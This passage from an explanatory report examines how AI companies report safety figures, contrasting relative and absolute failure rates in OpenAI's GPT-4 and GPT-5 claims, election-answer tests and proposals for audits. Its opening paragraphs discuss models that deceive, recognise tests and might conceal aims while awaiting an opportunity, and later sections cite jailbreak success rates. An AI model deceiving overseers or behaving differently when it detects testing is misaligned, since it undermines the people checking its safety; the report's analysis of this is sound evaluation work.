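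Training against deception is a partial solution for failures that testers can define and recognise, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or using files without permission. It reduces these failures substantially, and AISI has independently measured low rates of unsanctioned attacks in several newer models. But OpenAI's training removed only about half of the deception in realistic conversations, and most of the other evidence comes from developers.

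The problem is unsolved for a model that can recognise tests and conceal its aims, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether it has stopped deceiving people or is waiting for a better opportunity. This doesn't mean that today's models are waiting. Hobbhahn considers them too inconsistent for long-term scheming, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 was probably trying too hard to complete its task rather than pursuing a secret plan.

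## Safety percentages in company announcements

Most people learn about safety training from a single percentage in a company announcement, such as "82% less likely". Such figures are usually relative reductions. If a model used to fail on a share b of its replies and now fails on a share a, then

relative reduction = (b − a) / b.

Very different starting points can give the same result. For example, a 65% reduction could mean any of the following.

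| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Fewer failures per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 130 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 13 |
| 0.2% | 0.07% | 1.3 |

OpenAI made two prominent claims of this kind, in March 2023 and October 2025. Neither announcement included the absolute rates behind its headline figure.

### GPT-4 and the 82% reduction

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports this figure with a bar chart that has no printed values. The axis ends at 50%, so GPT-3.5 presumably failed on at most half of the prompts and GPT-4 on at most 9%, but both rates could be much lower. The passage with the claim doesn't give the number of prompts or identify who judged the answers. The chart has bars for two GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI doesn't specify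 which one is the baseline.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 followed its policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. If GPT-3.5 had followed them 60% of the time, for example, GPT-4's rate could be 77% (a relative increase of 29%) or 89% (an increase of 29 percentage points). A third claim is much clearer because it gives both models' rates. On RealToxicityPrompts, an existing research dataset, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.48%. That is a relative reduction of 89%, or a drop of 5.75 percentage points.

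Outsiders could test the released models with their own questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of both models and labelled the responses by hand (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). They also tried each question with a popular jailbreak. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered directly.

| Model and test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
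|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

In March, GPT-4 answered about ten times as many plain questions as GPT-3.5, the opposite of what OpenAI's claim would lead readers to expect. This suggests that the 82% depended heavily on the choice of prompts. It doesn't refute the claim, because the questions were different and a direct answer isn't necessarily harmful. By June GPT-4's rate had fallen by 76%, so the March result was out of date even though the model's name hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues think OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer.

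OpenAI later began publishing absolute scores. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives separate results for a standard set of harmful requests and a challenging one. On the standard set, GPT-4o responded safely 98% of the time and GPT-4.5 did so 99% of the time. On the challenging set, the scores were 83% and 85%. OpenAI could have described these results as a 50% reduction in unsafe answers on the standard set, or a 12% reduction on the challenging set. Instead, it described the two models as "generally on par". The 50% figure would also have been unreliable because the scores are rounded. A score of 98% can stand for anything from 97.5% to 98.5%, and 99% for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 80%. OpenAI also reported over-refusal, which the 82% claim leaves out.

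### The update for mental-health conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from three kinds of measurement.

| Subject | Fewer failures in real conversations | Acceptable responses in a hard test | Fewer failures according to clinicians |
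|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The headline range comes from the real conversations. Outsiders can't check it because the conversations are private and OpenAI gave no absolute failure rates for them. OpenAI counted any response that didn't fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, so a minor omission may count the same as a dangerous answer.

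The baselines also differ, since the first two columns of results use the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and random disagreement makes an improvement look smaller, so their smaller percentages don't necessarily mean that the automated results were inflated. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses, they would agree about 75% of the time. They would then measure a true fall in the failure rate from 40% to 10% as a fall from 43% to 22%, which is a reduction of 49% instead of 75%.

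The hard tests have a bias in the other direction. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded these tests, and OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet responding well. A new model can do better on such a test just by having different weaknesses. Suppose two models each fail in 10 out of 1,000 conversations, but only two of those failures are in the same conversations. On a test made from the first model's ten failures, the second model fails twice, an 80% reduction, although the models are equally safe overall.

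The result from real conversations doesn't have this problem, but it measures the effect of other safeguards along with the new model. By September 2025, OpenAI had begun switching some sensitive conversations to a different model partway through, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recorded by Willison (2025). OpenAI credits the reduction in self-harm failures to both additional safeguards and the improved model. It hardly matters to users which change helped, but a researcher who tested the new model alone might not find the same reduction.

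Some press coverage was less precise. Shafaq News' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to handle sensitive conversations "safely"* (2025) reported a reduction of "up to 80%", which applied only to emotional reliance, but a reader could easily have thought it applied to suicide.

The update probably helped, since all three kinds of measurement found an improvement in every subject area. The method is partial because the evidence comes from the developer and failures continued. OpenAI has since extended the work to danger signs that build up over a conversation, and in a later post it called recognising them "a difficult, long-term challenge".

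### From percentages to people

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The announcement didn't include the total number of users, but if there were 800 million a week, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people at the same total, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

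The updated model still failed on 9% of the hard self-harm conversations. It is tempting to multiply 1.2 million by 9% and conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad response. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The units don't match either, since one person may get dozens of relevant replies in a week. The calculation would have to be

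failures = people × relevant replies per person × failure rate in ordinary conversations of this kind.

If each person received five replies a week and 2% of those replies failed, there would have been 120,000 failures a week before the update, and a 65% reduction would leave 42,000. Both inputs are invented. OpenAI published neither the number of replies per person nor the failure rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real number of failures.

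The estimate of 1.2 million is also uncertain. OpenAI explains that its detection system has to allow false alarms to find enough real cases. As with content filters, most of the alarms could be false.

### Hard tests and ordinary use

OpenAI later published absolute rates for some of its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models from the GPT-5 series. It compared failures in real use with failures on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before. The table shows some of the largest disagreements between the two.

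| Harm | Models | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 4.7% → 1.3% (down 72%) | 5.0 → 3.7 (down 26%) |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 7.7% → 0% (down 100%) | 13.2 → 11.4 (down 14%) |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% (down 41%) | 53.0 → 88.7 (up 67%) |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 → 5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% (up 128%) | 35.2 → 19.7 (down 44%) |

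A company with the results in the second row could truthfully announce that it had eliminated failures on its test, although users would have noticed almost no difference. Even the 26% fall in self-harm failures could be due to chance, because it is based on about ten incidents for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, which had a larger sample.

In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the failure rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them, about what guessing would achieve. That result slightly understates how well the test works, because three of the six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts never produced a failure and so showed no change. In the other ten cases, the direction was right seven times.

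These figures cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models, so they can't confirm the October announcement, which concerned an update to GPT-5 Instant. They do show that a failure can become more common again. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, responses that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. The rates also depend on the accuracy of an automated grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, it would report five failures per 100,000 for a model that had none.

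Williams and colleagues propose a better way to predict failures before release. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. It also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. A detector classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

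The method predicted one kind of deception to be 21 times rarer than it turned out to be, and across all 20 categories its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. But outsiders can use a version of it with public data. Using old conversations from the WildChat collection, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category about 64% of the time.

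### Which version did the testers use?

An outside test can also mislead if it measures something other than the product people use. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

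Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Programmers use this interface to build their own products on a model, and it may lack features that a company adds to its own app. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT would show US users voting information from a partner, Democracy Works. A test that bypasses the app could miss such a feature.

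The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website, which makes Anthropic's explanation less likely. If half of the questions had gone through the developer interface and the website had been wrong only 10% of the time, the developer interface would have had to be wrong 57% of the time to produce an overall error rate of one in three. The nonprofit would probably have noticed such a large gap. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing the two error rates would show whether Anthropic's explanation is right. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the published rate for Copilot may be out of date.

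Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which most of the expert testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the test meaningless because it had used developer interfaces. This objection goes too far, since many people use products built on these interfaces, but any report of the results should specify the version tested.

Other tests of election answers used different questions and products. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers in 2026, even as accuracy improved. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 400 responses from each of six models, on voting in ten states. At that sample size, a measured error rate of 14% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. That margin accounts only for random sampling error, and the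 error rate could easily differ by more than that between an app and a developer interface.

### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations to developers:

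1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major form in which the company offers the model, since safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access.
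4. Specify how safeguards will become stricter as the model gives more help with biology, even within one official risk category.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Give vetted researchers special access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever this access involves weaker restrictions.

Applying the first recommendation to disallowed content in general would have filled most of the gaps in OpenAI's 82% claim. The third would help with disputes like the one over Claude's voting answers. GovAI also outlines overall "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker, similar to the grading by threat used here, but calls its framework preliminary.

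STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports, focuses on tests for dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. Developers following it would report details such as how a test relates to the threat, how graders scored the answers and how well people do on the same questions. These details would make it easier to judge whether a model needs strong safeguards, but they wouldn't show how strong its safeguards are.

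Current reporting falls far short of such standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks of all kinds. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party published a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A second measurement may therefore give a substantially different result from the number a company published, even when no one is attacking the model.

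Reuel and colleagues blame part of the problem on the work of filling in a new form for every test, which duplicates what companies already write in system cards. Their tool collects the information automatically from existing sources. It can show readers what is missing, but it can't supply details that a developer never published.

### Audits and company ratings

Independent auditors could examine evidence that companies don't want to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for such audits. A higher level means readers can be more confident in the auditor's conclusions, but it doesn't mean the company is safer.

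AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

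An auditor of the October 2025 claim, for instance, could inspect a sample of the private conversations, check the automated grader and confirm the absolute rates without publishing anyone's messages. Under the proposal, audit findings would also expire when their assumptions no longer hold, so a finding about GPT-4 in March 2023 would have needed renewal by June.

Auditors have their own conflicts of interest if the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want another body to supervise the auditors.

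Adoption so far is piecemeal. If AAL-1 was the peak of practice in January 2026, no company had completed a full AAL-2 audit by then. GovAI's summary doesn't name any developer that has adopted its recommendations, although some existing practices resemble parts of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card covers over-refusal, and Anthropic offers one model with either stricter or looser safeguards. FAR.AI built a leaderboard that applies the same attacks to several companies' models, without waiting for the companies to agree on a benchmark. Developers of open-weight models are often further behind. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone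 tested for it.

Company ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index cover things that a test of one model misses, including a company's policies and its willingness to disclose risks. They also let people compare companies, and a poor grade can embarrass a company into publishing more. But Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments depend on public information, which rarely has enough detail to show how a system behaves. A company could earn credit for publishing a figure like "65% fewer" that the raters cannot check. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that any particular safeguard works.

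### Reasons for withholding details

Developers give several reasons for keeping details private. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to describe GPT-4's size, training data and training method. User privacy prevents companies from publishing real conversations, and publishing test prompts would let developers train models on them. Some descriptions of successful attacks would help other attackers. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more scrutiny, agree that many details should stay confidential.

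These are good reasons to withhold prompts, conversations and working attacks, but not the number of test cases, the failure rates before and after, or the version tested. Williams and colleagues published failure rates per 100,000 replies without exposing any conversations, so OpenAI could probably have done the same in October 2025. A company may still fear that "five failures per 100,000" will make a worse headline than "65% fewer". This may be why the absolute numbers appeared in a technical paper nine months later.
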